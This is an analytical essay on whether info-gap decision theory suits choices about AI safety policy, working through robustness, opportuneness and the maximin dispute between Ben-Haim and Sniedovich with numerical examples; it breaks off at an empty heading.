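# Is Info-Gap Robustness a Sound Basis for Choosing AI Safety Policies?

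## The decision problem and how info-gap works

Info-gap decision theory is a method for choosing between options when the estimates behind the choice may be badly wrong. The user sets the worst acceptable result, then ranks the options by how large an error in the estimates each can tolerate before it falls short of that result. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed the method for problems in measurement and mechanics. Researchers have since applied it to endangered species, energy markets and monetary policy. It looks like a natural candidate for regulating artificial intelligence (AI), where many important estimates are shaky.

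Suppose a regulator must decide how strictly to control the release of new AI models. One adviser puts the chance of a serious accident in the coming year at one in a thousand, and another puts it at one in twenty. They also disagree about how bad the accident would be. The standard method is to multiply each possible harm by its probability, add up the results and pick the policy with the lowest expected loss. But that policy may be light rules under the first adviser's estimates and strict rules under the second's, and the regulator has to choose even though the record of past accidents is too short to settle who is right.

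### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from what he called true uncertainty, where they don't. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. An insurer with records of many thousands of house fires faces risk. Knight was concerned with entrepreneurs. According to *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence* (Ben-Haim 2018), he held that a new venture has too little history for anyone to calculate a frequency.

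Ben-Haim adds an argument that the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper reached independently. People's behaviour depends on what they know, and nobody can know today what someone will discover tomorrow, so future behaviour is partly unpredictable in principle. If that is right, more data will reduce the uncertainty about a fast-moving technology but not eliminate it.

Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot, 2016) uses the term for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which outcomes matter and how much, or what probabilities to start from. A regulator therefore faces deep uncertainty even if two advisers are each sure of their own probability estimate, as long as they cannot agree on one.

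Ben-Haim's own account of the term leans toward ignorance and leaves out disagreement between parties, which is the regulator's main problem. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Info-Gap Decision Theory (IG)*, recommends the method to people whose models will be much better next year, who deal with processes that change in poorly understood ways, or whose results depend on factors outside their knowledge or control.

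### The three parts of an info-gap analysis

We can illustrate the definitions with an invented example. A government institute tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. It expects 20 releases next year but has little confidence in that estimate. It can test up to 30 models in the year under plan A, or up to 40 under plan B, which needs more staff.

An analyst needs three things. The first is a model of outcomes, a rule that gives the result of each option for each value of the uncertain quantity. Here the rule is that the institute tests every release until it runs out of capacity. The second is the critical requirement, the worst outcome that the decision maker will accept. Suppose the institute insists that no release goes untested.

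The remaining part is a description of the uncertainty, and this is where info-gap departs from ordinary practice. Write u for the true number of releases and ũ for the nominal estimate, the best guess of 20. Around ũ the analyst draws a family of sets, U(α, ũ), one for each value of α from zero upward. The number α is the horizon of uncertainty, meaning the size of error that the analyst allows for. If errors are proportional to the estimate, the family is:

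U(α, ũ) = { u ≥ 0 : |u − ũ| ≤ αũ }

At α = 0 the set holds only the number 20. At α = 0.1 it runs from 18 to 22, at α = 0.5 from 10 to 30, and at α = 1 from 0 to 40. Each set contains all the smaller ones, and Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, makes this nesting the basic axiom of the theory. He describes two layers of ignorance. For a given α, nobody knows where in the set the true value lies. And nobody knows the right α either, so the family has no largest member. (Some quantities have natural limits. A probability cannot exceed one, for instance, but that limit comes from the definition of probability and tells the analyst nothing about the event.)

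The nested sets do not assign probabilities to the values inside them. They are compatible with infinitely many distributions and do not favour any of them, including the uniform distribution, which is itself a definite claim about likelihood. Ben-Haim (2010) calls it an error to assume that every value in a set is equally likely, as readers with statistical training tend to do.

### Robustness

The robustness of an option is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which the option is sure to meet the critical requirement. Let q stand for the option, R(q, u) for the result it gives when the true value is u, and c for the critical level. Where larger results are better:

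α̂(q, c) = the largest α such that R(q, u) ≥ c for every u in U(α, ũ)

The option must meet the requirement at every value of u in the set, so a single value at which it fails makes the horizon too wide. If the option fails even when the nominal estimate is exactly right, its robustness is zero.

The institute's plans can fail only if there are too many releases. The largest number in the set at horizon α is 20(1 + α). Plan A works as long as that number is no more than 30, which gives α = 0.5. Plan B works up to 40, which gives α = 1.0. The number of releases can therefore be 50 per cent above the estimate before plan A fails and 100 per cent above it before plan B fails, so plan B ranks higher.

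Ben-Haim calls the strategy robust satisficing. Herbert Simon's verb "satisfice" means to seek a result that is good enough instead of the best one available. Someone who uses info-gap does maximise the tolerance for error, but requires only that the result be good enough.

A robustness of 0.5 does not measure how likely an error of 50 per cent is. Even plan B's robustness of 1.0 may be too little if the number of releases doubled last year, while plan A's is probably ample if that number has hardly changed in a decade. Ben-Haim accepts this, and treats how much robustness is enough as a value judgment that the decision maker has to make with the help of the analysis. That seems fair, but it leaves the regulator to decide much of what they wanted the method to settle.

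### Robustness curves and the price of a stricter requirement

An analyst can vary the critical requirement and plot each option's robustness against it to get its robustness curve. For example, the institute might consider keeping some test slots in reserve for emergencies, or letting a few releases through untested.

| Critical requirement | Robustness of plan A | Robustness of plan B |
|---|---|---|
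| Leave at most 10 releases untested | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Test every release | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Test every release and keep 5 slots spare | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Test every release and keep 10 slots spare | 0 | 0.5 |
| Test every release and keep 20 slots spare | 0 | 0 |

Making the requirement stricter lowers robustness and can never raise it. The slope of the curve shows how fast robustness falls, which here is 0.05 for each extra spare slot required under either plan. Ben-Haim regards this trade-off as one of two properties that every info-gap robustness function has.

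He calls the other one zeroing. If the estimate of 20 is right, plan A leaves exactly ten slots spare. If the requirement is also exactly ten, one additional release breaks it, so the robustness is zero. Likewise, for any option, the result that the best model predicts has no robustness to errors in that model. Ben-Haim concludes from this that it is irresponsible to rank options by their predicted results when uncertainty is deep. The mathematics is sound and close to trivial, but the conclusion goes beyond it. A prediction that is as likely to be too high as too low also has zero robustness in this sense, yet it may still be a decent guide to which option does better on average. Zeroing does establish that nobody should count on getting the predicted result.

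The curves for plans A and B never cross, because plan B has more capacity whatever the institute demands. When two curves do cross, the decision maker's preference depends on how much they demand. In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2008) proved that, for linear models with symmetric errors, two curves cross if and only if the option that looks better on the estimates is also more sensitive to error.

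Ben-Haim's worked case is a small electric switch that must move at least a distance x when a force of 1 acts on it. The distance is the force divided by the device's stiffness, which is uncertain. A new design has an estimated stiffness of 1/6, which predicts a movement of 6, but engineers have little experience with it and its error scale is 1. The standard design has an estimated stiffness of 1/3, which predicts a movement of 3, with an error scale of 1/3. The robustness is 1/x − 1/6 for the new design and 3/x − 1 for the standard one, and the two are equal at x = 2.4. An engineer who needs a movement of 2 gets a robustness of 0.33 from the new design and 0.5 from the standard one, and should keep the standard design. If the requirement is 2.8, the figures are 0.19 and 0.07, and the engineer should choose the new design even though its stiffness is more uncertain.

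Ben-Haim calls this an innovation dilemma and gives a non-mathematical example involving AI. A democracy could supervise its nuclear weapons with current technology and human judgment, or with a new system that relies far more on automated sensors and AI to assess threats. The new system promises better safety and readiness but is much less familiar. Robustness favours keeping the current system if it meets the requirements by a wide margin, but the case for the new one gets stronger if the current one barely meets them. Without numbers, Ben-Haim judges robustness by five proxies: how fast a system recovers, whether it has backups, whether people can modify it on the spot, whether they can adjust it over the years, and how many of the relevant considerations it takes into account. AI regulators, who will often lack a model to compute with, can use this advice. But it is much looser than the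 formal theory, and two analysts could easily score the same system differently.

The uncertain quantity can itself be a probability, which matters for AI policy because the advisers disagree largely about one. In another version of the switch problem, the device fails if its stiffness is more than three standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of 0.00135 under the standard bell curve. Engineers rarely have good data on such extremes, so Ben-Haim lets the tails of the curve vary by a fraction α. If the tolerated failure probability is between one and two times the estimate, the robustness is the tolerated probability divided by the estimate, minus one. Tolerating a failure probability of 0.002 therefore gives a robustness of about 0.48. A regulator can thus apply info-gap to a probability without trusting it, although the calculation still starts from someone's estimate.

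### Opportuneness

Errors can also be lucky. For these Ben-Haim defines a second function, opportuneness, as the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which a windfall becomes possible, where a windfall is some result much better than expected. If w is the windfall level:

β̂(q, w) = the smallest α such that R(q, u) ≥ w for at least one u in U(α, ũ)

Robustness requires every value in the set to be good enough, whereas opportuneness requires only one to be wonderful. A small opportuneness figure is good because it means a slight surprise could bring about the windfall.

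Suppose that under plan A the institute can move staff from testing to research once releases fall to 16 a year. At horizon α the smallest number of releases in the set is 20(1 − α), which reaches 16 at α = 0.2. Plan A's opportuneness value is therefore 0.2. Releases would have to fall at least 20 per cent below the estimate to free staff for research, and they may not fall that far.

The two functions can rank the same options differently. Better knowledge can also improve one and worsen the other. In the switch example, a more reliable estimate of the stiffness raises robustness but makes a windfall harder to reach, because there is less room for the outcome to be better than predicted. Ben-Haim expects most decision makers to go by robustness and use opportuneness for fine-tuning, such as breaking ties. That priority seems right for AI safety, where the worry is mostly about harm.

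### Where the method came from

Ben-Haim came to the subject from nuclear science, with a Berkeley doctorate in 1978 for a thesis in nuclear physics and a career at the Technion from that year on, according to Ben-Haim's résumé (2023). The first problem, according to the Technion's *Assay of Material*, was to measure a small amount of radioactive or toxic substance scattered through a block of other material. The block absorbs part of the radiation, so the detector's reading depends on where the substance sits. Nobody knows that position, and any probability distribution for it would need strong assumptions or a great deal of data. Ben-Haim's 1985 work on this problem contained an early version of the nested sets. The Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* traces the later steps through mechanical systems and a theory of mechanical reliability to a general theory of decision, which the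 Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* dates to Ben-Haim's books of 2001 and 2006. By 2008 Ben-Haim could cite work by others on conservation, timber harvests, monetary policy and the inspection of shipping containers. Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi (2019), in *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems*, review a large literature on energy in which, for example, a buyer of electricity asks how far the market price could rise before the bill exceeds a set budget. Researchers have also used info-gap to study climate policy and strategic intelligence. In most of the engineering cases, one team has a single estimate, such as a price forecast, and worries that it is wrong.

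### Other methods, and the estimate in dispute

One alternative to info-gap is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The statistician Abraham Wald put it into modern form in the 1940s, and it is called minimax when outcomes are losses. Another is robust decision making (RDM), a method from the American research institute RAND in which analysts test policies over many simulated futures and look for the conditions in which each policy fails. A third, imprecise probability, represents belief by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so the regulator could keep both advisers' figures.

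*Managing deep uncertainty* lists both info-gap and RDM among the approaches to such problems, and notes that combining them is increasingly common. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) warns risk analysts against committing to any one method. Critics argue that info-gap is maximin under another name. The most persistent of them, Moshe Sniedovich, objects in *You can't be a prophet in your own land!* that info-gap protects only against small disturbances around a nominal value.

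Both complaints concern the best guess, ũ. Ben-Haim replies that an info-gap analyst never assumes the best guess is correct, since the purpose is to find out how wrong it can be. He also grants that changing the best guess will usually change the decision. In the switch example, a small change is enough. At a required movement of 2, the standard design has a robustness of 0.5 and the new design 0.33, so the standard design is preferred. If a second engineer estimates the standard design's stiffness at 0.40 instead of 0.33 and changes nothing else, its robustness drops to 0.30 and the new design is preferred.

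The testing institute would face the same pressure. Suppose an outside group expects 35 releases next year. Plan A then fails even if that estimate is exactly right, and plan B's robustness falls from 1.0 to about 0.14. Plan B still ranks first, but if it costs twice as much as plan A, only the people who expect 20 releases, not 35, can reasonably settle for plan A.

The regulator's two advisers give estimates of one in twenty and one in a thousand. A proportional error of 0.98 in the first estimate is enough to reach the second, but it takes an error of 49 in the second to reach the first. On this scale, the same gap is fifty times wider when measured from the lower estimate. A different scale, such as one that counts factors of ten, would make the distances equal, but someone would have to choose it. The definition of robustness also doesn't determine whose estimate should be ũ, the centre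 of the sets, so it is unclear what an info-gap ranking is worth when the advisers disagree about ũ.

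## Is info-gap a form of maximin?

Researchers have studied maximin for some eighty years and know its faults well. If info-gap is a form of maximin, a regulator should expect it to have the same faults. Sniedovich published a correct proof in 2007 that info-gap is a case of maximin, but Ben-Haim correctly replies that the two rules can lead to different choices.

### Wald's model

Wald took the idea from game theory, where John von Neumann had studied contests between two players with opposed interests. In Wald's version the decision maker plays against "nature", which stands for everything outside the decision maker's control. The decision maker moves first and picks an option d. Nature then picks whichever state of the world s is worst for that option. If f(d, s) is the reward, the smallest reward that d can bring is its security level, and maximin picks the option with the highest one:

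max over d of [ min over s in S(d) of f(d, s) ]

S(d) is the set of states that nature can choose from. This set may differ between options, which matters for the proof.

Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, illustrates maximin with four envelopes, of which you may open one. The first holds 10, 20, 300 or 786 Australian dollars. The second holds either 2 dollars or one of five amounts above 100,000 dollars, the largest being 500 million. The third holds 201 or 202 dollars, and the fourth holds 200. The smallest possible amounts, or security levels, are 10, 2, 201 and 200 dollars, so maximin picks the third envelope, though most people would surely take the second. Sniedovich accepts that maximin is extremely conservative and can make protection very expensive.

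### The proof

The publisher of Ben-Haim's *Information Gap Decision Theory* (2001) advertised info-gap as a "distinctive new theory", and the second edition, which Sniedovich quotes, called it "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Ben-Haim also denied that info-gap is a worst-case analysis, on the grounds that its family of nested sets has no known worst case.

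Under Wald's model, the analyst can choose what counts as a decision, a state and a reward, and Sniedovich uses that freedom in the proof. Sniedovich has the decision maker pick both an option q and the horizon α, which would normally describe the uncertainty. A decision is therefore a pair (q, α), which works like a bet that q will meet the requirement for every error up to α. Nature then picks the true value u, but only from U(α, ũ), the set that the bet covers. The payoff is α if the result meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't.

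The testing institute expects 20 releases and can test 30 under plan A or 40 under plan B. If it bets on plan A with α = 0.4, the worst case is 28 releases, which plan A can handle, so the payoff is 0.4. With α = 0.6, the worst case is 32 releases, so plan A fails and the payoff is 0. The best bet on plan A is α = 0.5, and the best bet on plan B is α = 1.0. The maximin choice is therefore plan B with α = 1.0. Info-gap also selects plan B, whose robustness is 1.0.

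The general argument has three steps:

1. Fix a pair (q, α). If every u in U(α, ũ) meets the requirement, the lowest payoff is α. If even one u does not, nature picks it and the lowest payoff is 0.
2. Keep q fixed and look for the best α. It is the largest α at which every u in the set meets the requirement, and that is the definition of robustness, α̂(q, c).
3. Now compare the options. The one with the highest payoff is the one with the greatest robustness.

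Sniedovich assumes that every option meets the requirement when the nominal estimate is right, so a payoff of 0 can safely represent failure. Later versions set the payoff for failure to minus infinity, which rules out choices that fail the requirement.

The proof also answers Ben-Haim's point that the whole family of sets need not have a worst member. He is right about that, but an info-gap calculation looks for the worst value in one set at a time. At a horizon of 0.5, the worst case for the institute is 30 releases, and the analyst has to find that number to work out plan A's robustness. According to *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, a page on Sniedovich's website, Ben-Haim has twice said in public that the proof is mathematically correct. That is only one side's account, but the proof is correct and short enough to check by hand.

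### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim argues that info-gap and maximin are not identical because they sometimes recommend different options. He shows this with a diagram of two crossing curves, and invented numbers can illustrate the same point. Suppose that option 1 guarantees a reward of 6 − α if the error is no larger than α, and option 2 guarantees 8 − 2α. Option 2 is better if the estimates are correct, but as α grows, its guaranteed reward falls twice as fast as option 1's.

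| Largest error allowed for (α) | Reward guaranteed by option 1 | Reward guaranteed by option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

Someone who knows that the error cannot exceed 3 can apply maximin by reading across the bottom row. Option 1 guarantees a reward of 3 and option 2 guarantees 2, so they choose option 1. An info-gap user instead starts from a requirement, say a reward of at least 5, and reads down each column to find the error at which the guaranteed reward drops to 5. That error is 1 for option 1 and 1.5 for option 2, so they choose option 2.

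Using the same table, a maximin user fixes the horizon and compares worst outcomes, while an info-gap user fixes the required outcome and compares horizons. Ben-Haim and Demertzis (2015), in *Decision making in times of uncertainty*, show algebraically for a bank's choice between two loan portfolios that the robustness curve is the inverse of the curve that gives the worst outcome at each horizon. They also say that maximin requires a judgment about how large the error could be, while info-gap requires one about the worst result the bank can accept. The rules sometimes agree. In the table, an info-gap user who required only 3 would also pick option 1, with a robustness of 3 against 2.5.

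Ben-Haim's info-gap user sticks with option 2 even after learning that the error could be as large as 3, when neither option guarantees the required 5. There can be a good reason for this. Suppose one error, u, affects both options, so that the rewards are 6 − u and 8 − 2u. Option 1 then reaches 5 only if u is at most 1, while option 2 reaches it if u is at most 1.5. Option 2 succeeds whenever option 1 does, so its chance of success is at least as good whatever the probabilities are.

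Ben-Haim proved a general version of this in 2008, which he calls a proxy theorem. If the result depends on a single uncertain number and always moves in one direction as that number rises, the more robust option is at least as likely to meet a one-sided requirement, such as a minimum reward. For linear models with several uncertain numbers, he needs a further assumption, roughly that the nested sets reflect enough of the real variation to put all the options on a common scale. The theorem often fails for two-sided requirements, such as keeping inflation within a band, because guarding against one kind of miss tends to make the other more likely. An AI regulator will usually face several uncertain quantities, so it can't assume that the more robust policy is more likely to succeed.

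### Why both sides are right

Sniedovich (2008), in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, objects that this comparison uses the wrong maximin model. That model fixes the horizon in advance and leaves out the critical requirement, neither of which Wald's theory calls for. Sniedovich argues that examining this one model cannot show that no maximin model matches info-gap. If we apply the maximin model from the proof to the table, with a requirement of 5, the best bet on option 1 yields 1 and the best bet on option 2 yields 1.5, so maximin picks option 2, as info-gap does.

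So the maximin choice is option 1 or option 2, depending on how the analyst sets up the game. Sniedovich has shown that info-gap belongs to the family of maximin models. Ben-Haim has shown that it differs from the best-known member of that family, in which the payoffs are the original rewards and the horizon is fixed. Both claims can be true, and much of the dispute comes from using "maximin" for both the family and that member. Sniedovich distinguishes the two. When two info-gap users, Bryan Beresford-Smith and Colin Thompson, wrote in 2009 that the theory was "formally equivalent" to Wald's model, he welcomed the admission but corrected the wording, saying that info-gap is an instance of the model, which is far more general.

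Maximin is a very large family of problems. Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, proved that it includes every problem of the form "make this quantity as large as possible, provided that a condition holds in every case". It even includes ordinary maximisation, which can be treated as a maximin problem with only one possible state of nature. We therefore learn rather little about a method from knowing that it belongs to the family. Info-gap's search for the worst value in each set is stronger evidence that it is related to maximin, because ordinary maximisation involves no such search.

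Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe an info-gap user's choice as maximin, or a maximin user's choice as info-gap, by attributing suitable beliefs or requirements to that person. Someone who picks option 2 could be using maximin with a horizon of 1.5, where the guarantees are 4.5 and 5. Someone who picks option 1 could be using info-gap with a requirement of 3. Ben-Haim adds that algorithms for finding maximin strategies can often compute info-gap robustness too. But he insists that the person making the choice can't choose their beliefs to fit, as the observer can. A regulator who believes that the error could reach 3 cannot decide to believe that it stops at 1.5 because that gives a more comfortable answer.

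That is a fair point about practice, but it doesn't affect the theorem. Whether or not info-gap is called maximin, the regulator needs to know that two consultants with the same table may give opposite advice if one asks "how bad could it get?" and the other asks "how wrong can we be?"

### Novelty

The claim that info-gap is radically different from all earlier theories is wrong. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) identifies info-gap's robustness formula as the radius of stability, which measures how far a quantity can move from its nominal value before a system stops behaving acceptably. According to Sniedovich, researchers in numerical analysis and control theory have used this measure since at least 1962. Info-gap is similarly related to gamma-minimax, the rule of choosing the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a set of probability distributions.

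Opportuneness, which concerns lucky errors, also has a classical counterpart in maximax, an optimistic rule in which nature cooperates with the decision maker. Sniedovich's device works here too. The decision maker picks an option and a horizon α, nature picks the most helpful value in the set, and the payoff is −α if the windfall arrives and minus infinity if it doesn't. The best payoff then comes from the smallest horizon at which a windfall is possible, which is Ben-Haim's definition of opportuneness.

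Some users of the theory came to share these doubts. David Fox, an Australian researcher who had published papers using info-gap, wrote in 2009 of a "growing unease" that it was a variant of existing methods. Ben-Haim's own wording also softened. His 2010 book, which Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), describes info-gap as related to minimax but different from it, and says the two sometimes agree. But Sniedovich was still publishing criticism of Ben-Haim's work twelve years later, in *Review 2-2022* (2022).

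Ben-Haim can still take credit for a convenient way to organise an analysis using nested sets and robustness curves. A regulator has little reason to care who invented the formula, since old methods can produce good advice. Engineers have relied on worst-case methods for decades.

### Which objections to maximin carry over

Ben-Haim and Demertzis list two standard criticisms of minimax. The first is that planning as if the worst will always happen is needlessly expensive. The second is that the worst case is probably rare, so the planner is relying on the event they know least about.

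The critical requirement helps a great deal with the second. To use maximin on the original losses, an AI regulator must say how bad an accident could possibly be, and nobody knows. Ben-Haim warns that an analysis including everything the laws of science allow may be uselessly conservative. Every policy short of a ban might come out equally terrible. With info-gap, the regulator must instead say how much harm is tolerable. That is a hard political question, but a public body has the standing to answer it.

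The objection about lost benefits still holds in a weaker form. As the switch example showed, info-gap does not always favour the most cautious option. But for any given requirement, it prefers the more robust option, however much benefit is lost. Suppose that one licensing scheme keeps harm tolerable up to a horizon of 3, and another reaches 4 by blocking nearly every useful release. Info-gap ranks the second scheme higher unless the regulator also requires some minimum benefit. Ben-Haim allows several requirements at once, so adding this one is easy if someone notices that it is needed.

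Info-gap also judges an option by its single worst value, however unlikely, as maximin does. Suppose option X yields exactly 5 for all errors up to 1.4 and nothing beyond that. Option Y yields 100 everywhere except at one value, 1.3 from the estimate, where it yields 4.9. If the requirement is 5, info-gap ranks X above Y. Hardly anyone would agree unless they had a special reason to fear that one value.

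The critical requirement even adds a fault that plain maximin lacks. In Sniedovich's version of the game, any failure to meet the requirement scores 0, however large or small. So info-gap could pick option 2 in the table, where the reward may fall to 2, over option 1, where it cannot fall below 3. If a reward of 3 means a bad year and 2 means a catastrophe, a regulator who thinks errors of size 3 are possible should want option 1. Info-gap would pick it if the regulator set the requirement at 3 instead of 5. For AI safety, therefore, at least one requirement should probably mark the threshold for catastrophe, even if the regulator hopes for much better.

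Sniedovich accepts maximin itself and notes that specialists in robust optimisation routinely use it properly. In the 2007 paper, he objects to where info-gap applies maximin, because the answer stays the same however far the range of possible values extends beyond the sets the analyst has examined.

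## Does the method look only near the estimate?

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that an info-gap analyst examines each option only in the neighbourhood of the best guess. He calls this local robustness, as opposed to global robustness, which would cover every value the uncertain quantity could have. The difference matters a good deal in AI policy, because one adviser's estimate may lie far outside the neighbourhood examined around another's.

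### The stability radius

*Review 2-2022* collects some early uses of the stability radius, which Sniedovich identifies with info-gap robustness. In 1957 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used the term for the distance beyond which outside forces sweep stars away. Two mathematicians defined it in 1962 as the radius of the largest circle inside which a numerical formula remains stable. Sanjo Zlobec, who works on optimisation, later described it as how far one can strain a whole system evenly before it begins to break down, and gave an overloaded power grid as an example.

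Let p̃ be the nominal value of some parameter, and let B(r, p̃) be the ball of all values within a distance r of it. Then:

stability radius = the largest r such that the system is stable at every p in B(r, p̃)

If we replace "the system is stable" with "the option meets the critical requirement", and the ball with U(α, ũ), we get the definition of robustness. Engineers often define the stability radius the other way round, as the size of the smallest disturbance that makes the system unstable. Similarly, an option's robustness is the distance from the estimate to the nearest value at which the option fails. For the testing institute's plan A, that value is just above 30 releases, 50% more than the estimate of 20, so its robustness is 0.5, and nothing else about the plan affects this figure.

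Info-gap is somewhat more flexible than the textbook versions, because Ben-Haim lets the uncertain item be a curve or a probability distribution as well as a number, but the calculation is the same.

The nominal value means different things in the two cases. An engineer who designs a motor to run at a certain speed has chosen that speed, and the controls keep the motor close to it, so small disturbances are the main worry. The institute's figure of 20 releases is a guess about what companies will do, and nothing keeps the actual number near it.

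### The invariance theorem

Sniedovich turned the objection into a theorem. Let T be the set of values the uncertain quantity could take, and let α* be the robustness of the most robust option. If T contains U(α* + ε, ũ) for some ε > 0, however small, then α* is the same whatever else T contains.

At horizon α*, the best option meets the requirement at every value in U(α*, ũ). At any larger horizon, even the best option fails somewhere in the corresponding set. Adding more distant values to T cannot remove that failure or create a new one inside U(α*, ũ), so α* does not change. The small ε ensures that T reaches far enough to include a failure.

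The institute might believe there could be up to 50 releases next year, or up to 500, or up to 50,000. Plan A has a robustness of 0.5 and plan B a robustness of 1.0 in all three cases. The theorem would not apply if the maximum were 35, because plan B would then never fail.

Sniedovich concludes that info-gap ignores severe uncertainty rather than dealing with it. Ben-Haim presents the same property as an advantage, because it lets an analyst use the method without knowing how large the errors could be. I doubt that the theorem alone can settle this disagreement. The distance from a house to the nearest river doesn't depend on the size of the country, and that isn't a flaw in the measurement. The values that the analyst leaves out matter only if they would have changed the decision.

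Looking at the whole range would not change how the institute's plans rank, because plan B copes with everything plan A can handle and more. The ranking also stays the same whenever there is one uncertain quantity and every option's result gets steadily worse as that quantity rises. It can change when options fail in different parts of the range, or when an option fails at some values and works again beyond them.

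### Two assets and several estimates

Sniedovich illustrates the problem with a simplified version of an investment example from Ben-Haim's 2006 book. An investor splits one unit of money between two assets, with a share d in the first and the rest in the second. Each unit invested in the first asset will be worth u₁ and each unit in the second u₂, so the investor ends up with:

d·u₁ + (1 − d)·u₂

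The critical requirement is a return of 10. Sniedovich measures error as straight-line distance on a graph with u₁ on one axis and u₂ on the other, so the set at horizon α is a disc of radius α around the estimate (ũ₁, ũ₂). The lowest return anywhere in the disc is:

d·ũ₁ + (1 − d)·ũ₂ − α√(d² + (1 − d)²)

The square root shows how fast the return falls when the values move in the most harmful direction. It is 1 if the investor puts everything in one asset and about 0.71 if they split the money equally, which is the usual benefit of diversifying. Setting the lowest return equal to 10 and solving for α gives the robustness:

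α̂ = [d·ũ₁ + (1 − d)·ũ₂ − 10] / √(d² + (1 − d)²)

When both estimated values are above 10, the robustness is largest at d = (ũ₁ − 10)/(ũ₁ + ũ₂ − 20). If the estimate is (16, 14), the investor should put 3/5 in the first asset. The predicted return is then 15.2, which is 5.2 above the requirement, and dividing 5.2 by 0.721 gives a robustness of 7.21. If the estimate is (20, 20), the investor should put 1/2 in each asset, and the robustness is 14.14.

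Sniedovich asks why anyone severely uncertain should prefer the first answer to the second. He also shows that as the estimate moves step by step from (10, 20) to (20, 10), the recommended share in the first asset rises from zero to 100%. The table adds one estimate from that path, (12, 18), and shows how the 3/5 split performs under each estimate.

| Estimate | Most robust share in first asset | Its robustness | Robustness of the 3/5 split |
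|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 14) | 3/5 | 7.21 | 7.21 |
| (20, 20) | 1/2 | 14.14 | 13.87 |
| (12, 18) | 1/5 | 8.25 | 6.10 |

The figure of 14.14 is no reason to prefer the equal split. If both assets are worth exactly 10, every split returns exactly 10, and if both are worth slightly less, every split fails. No split can therefore have a robustness greater than the distance from the estimate to the point (10, 10). That distance is 7.21 from (16, 14) and 14.14 from (20, 20), so the second analyst gets a higher figure just by being more optimistic. A regulator comparing the robustness that two AI companies report for their safety plans should remember that the company that assumes less danger will tend to report the larger number for the same plan. Sniedovich sensibly recommends writing the estimate into the notation, as α̂(q, c | ũ), and speaking of robustness "in the neighborhood of" that estimate.

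But the example supports info-gap more than Sniedovich allows. The 3/5 split is only 2 per cent less robust than the best one when the estimate is (20, 20). The point (12, 18) is 5.66 away from (16, 14), which is inside the disc of radius 7.21. An investor who starts from (16, 14) and chooses the 3/5 split is therefore sure of an adequate return, 14.4, even if the analyst who believes in (12, 18) is exactly right. The two analysts disagree about which split is best, but both can accept this one. Someone who only wants an adequate result has no reason to mind that a different estimate would have led to a different choice.

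Sniedovich also objects that the disc is tiny compared with the whole plane of possible values. That is true of every disc, even one with a radius of a billion, because the plane is infinite. The 3/5 split meets the requirement everywhere on one side of a straight line through (10, 10), which is half of the plane.

### An option that fails only near the estimate

*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* gives a more damaging example, in which two options must each keep a loss at or below 6. The best guess of an uncertain quantity is 0, but its true value could be any number, positive or negative. The first option's loss rises steadily as the true value moves away from the guess in either direction. The second option's loss exceeds the limit in a region close to the guess, but eventually falls in both directions.

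Suppose the estimate of u is 0 and the requirement is a loss of at most 6. Option P has a loss of 4 + |u|, so it meets the requirement when u is between −2 and 2. Option Q has a loss of 7 − (u − 2)², so it fails only when u is between 1 and 3. P has a robustness of 2 and Q has a robustness of 1, so info-gap ranks P first. Yet if u could be anywhere from −100 to 100, Q meets the requirement on 99 per cent of that range and P on only 2 per cent. P's loss can reach 104, while Q's never exceeds 7.

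Sniedovich considers an option like Q obviously far more robust. Most people would probably agree, but comparing 99 per cent with 2 per cent treats every part of the range as equally important. That is close to assuming that all values are equally likely, which is hard to reconcile with Sniedovich's description of severe uncertainty as free of likelihoods.

A better test is how accurate the best guess would have to be for info-gap's ranking to be right. Suppose the true value follows a bell curve centred on the guess of 0, whose standard deviation is the typical error.

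| Typical error | Chance that P meets the requirement | Chance that Q meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 84% |
| 1.7 | 76% | 76% |
| 10 | 16% | 92% |

If the typical error is 1, info-gap picks the better option. If the typical error is 10, info-gap picks an option that will probably fail over one that will almost certainly succeed. The info-gap calculation is the same in both cases because it does not account for the quality of the guess.

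### Can the estimate be both poor and useful?

Sniedovich presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If the estimate is good, it makes sense to focus on its neighbourhood, but then the uncertainty is not severe and ordinary methods would do. If the estimate is poor, the true value is no more likely to be near it than anywhere else, so there is no reason to focus there. He compares the second case to the programmer's rule of "garbage in, garbage out", because an analysis that starts from a wild guess will produce a result that is also a wild guess.

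The dilemma leaves out a large middle ground. The institute has little confidence in its estimate of 20 releases, but it surely finds 25 more believable than 25,000, even if it can't say how much more. Many public policy estimates are like this. It is reasonable to call such uncertainty severe and still guard against small errors before large ones.

But this defence assumes that values nearer the estimate are more likely, and the nested sets contain no such assumption. The assumption is also not enough to justify the method, because small errors are more likely than large ones in every row of the table above, and info-gap still goes badly wrong in the last row. The user also has to believe that the typical error is fairly small compared with the distances at which the options first fail. For options P and Q those distances are 2 and 1, and the ranking is right only if the typical error is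 below about 1.7.

### Ben-Haim's replies

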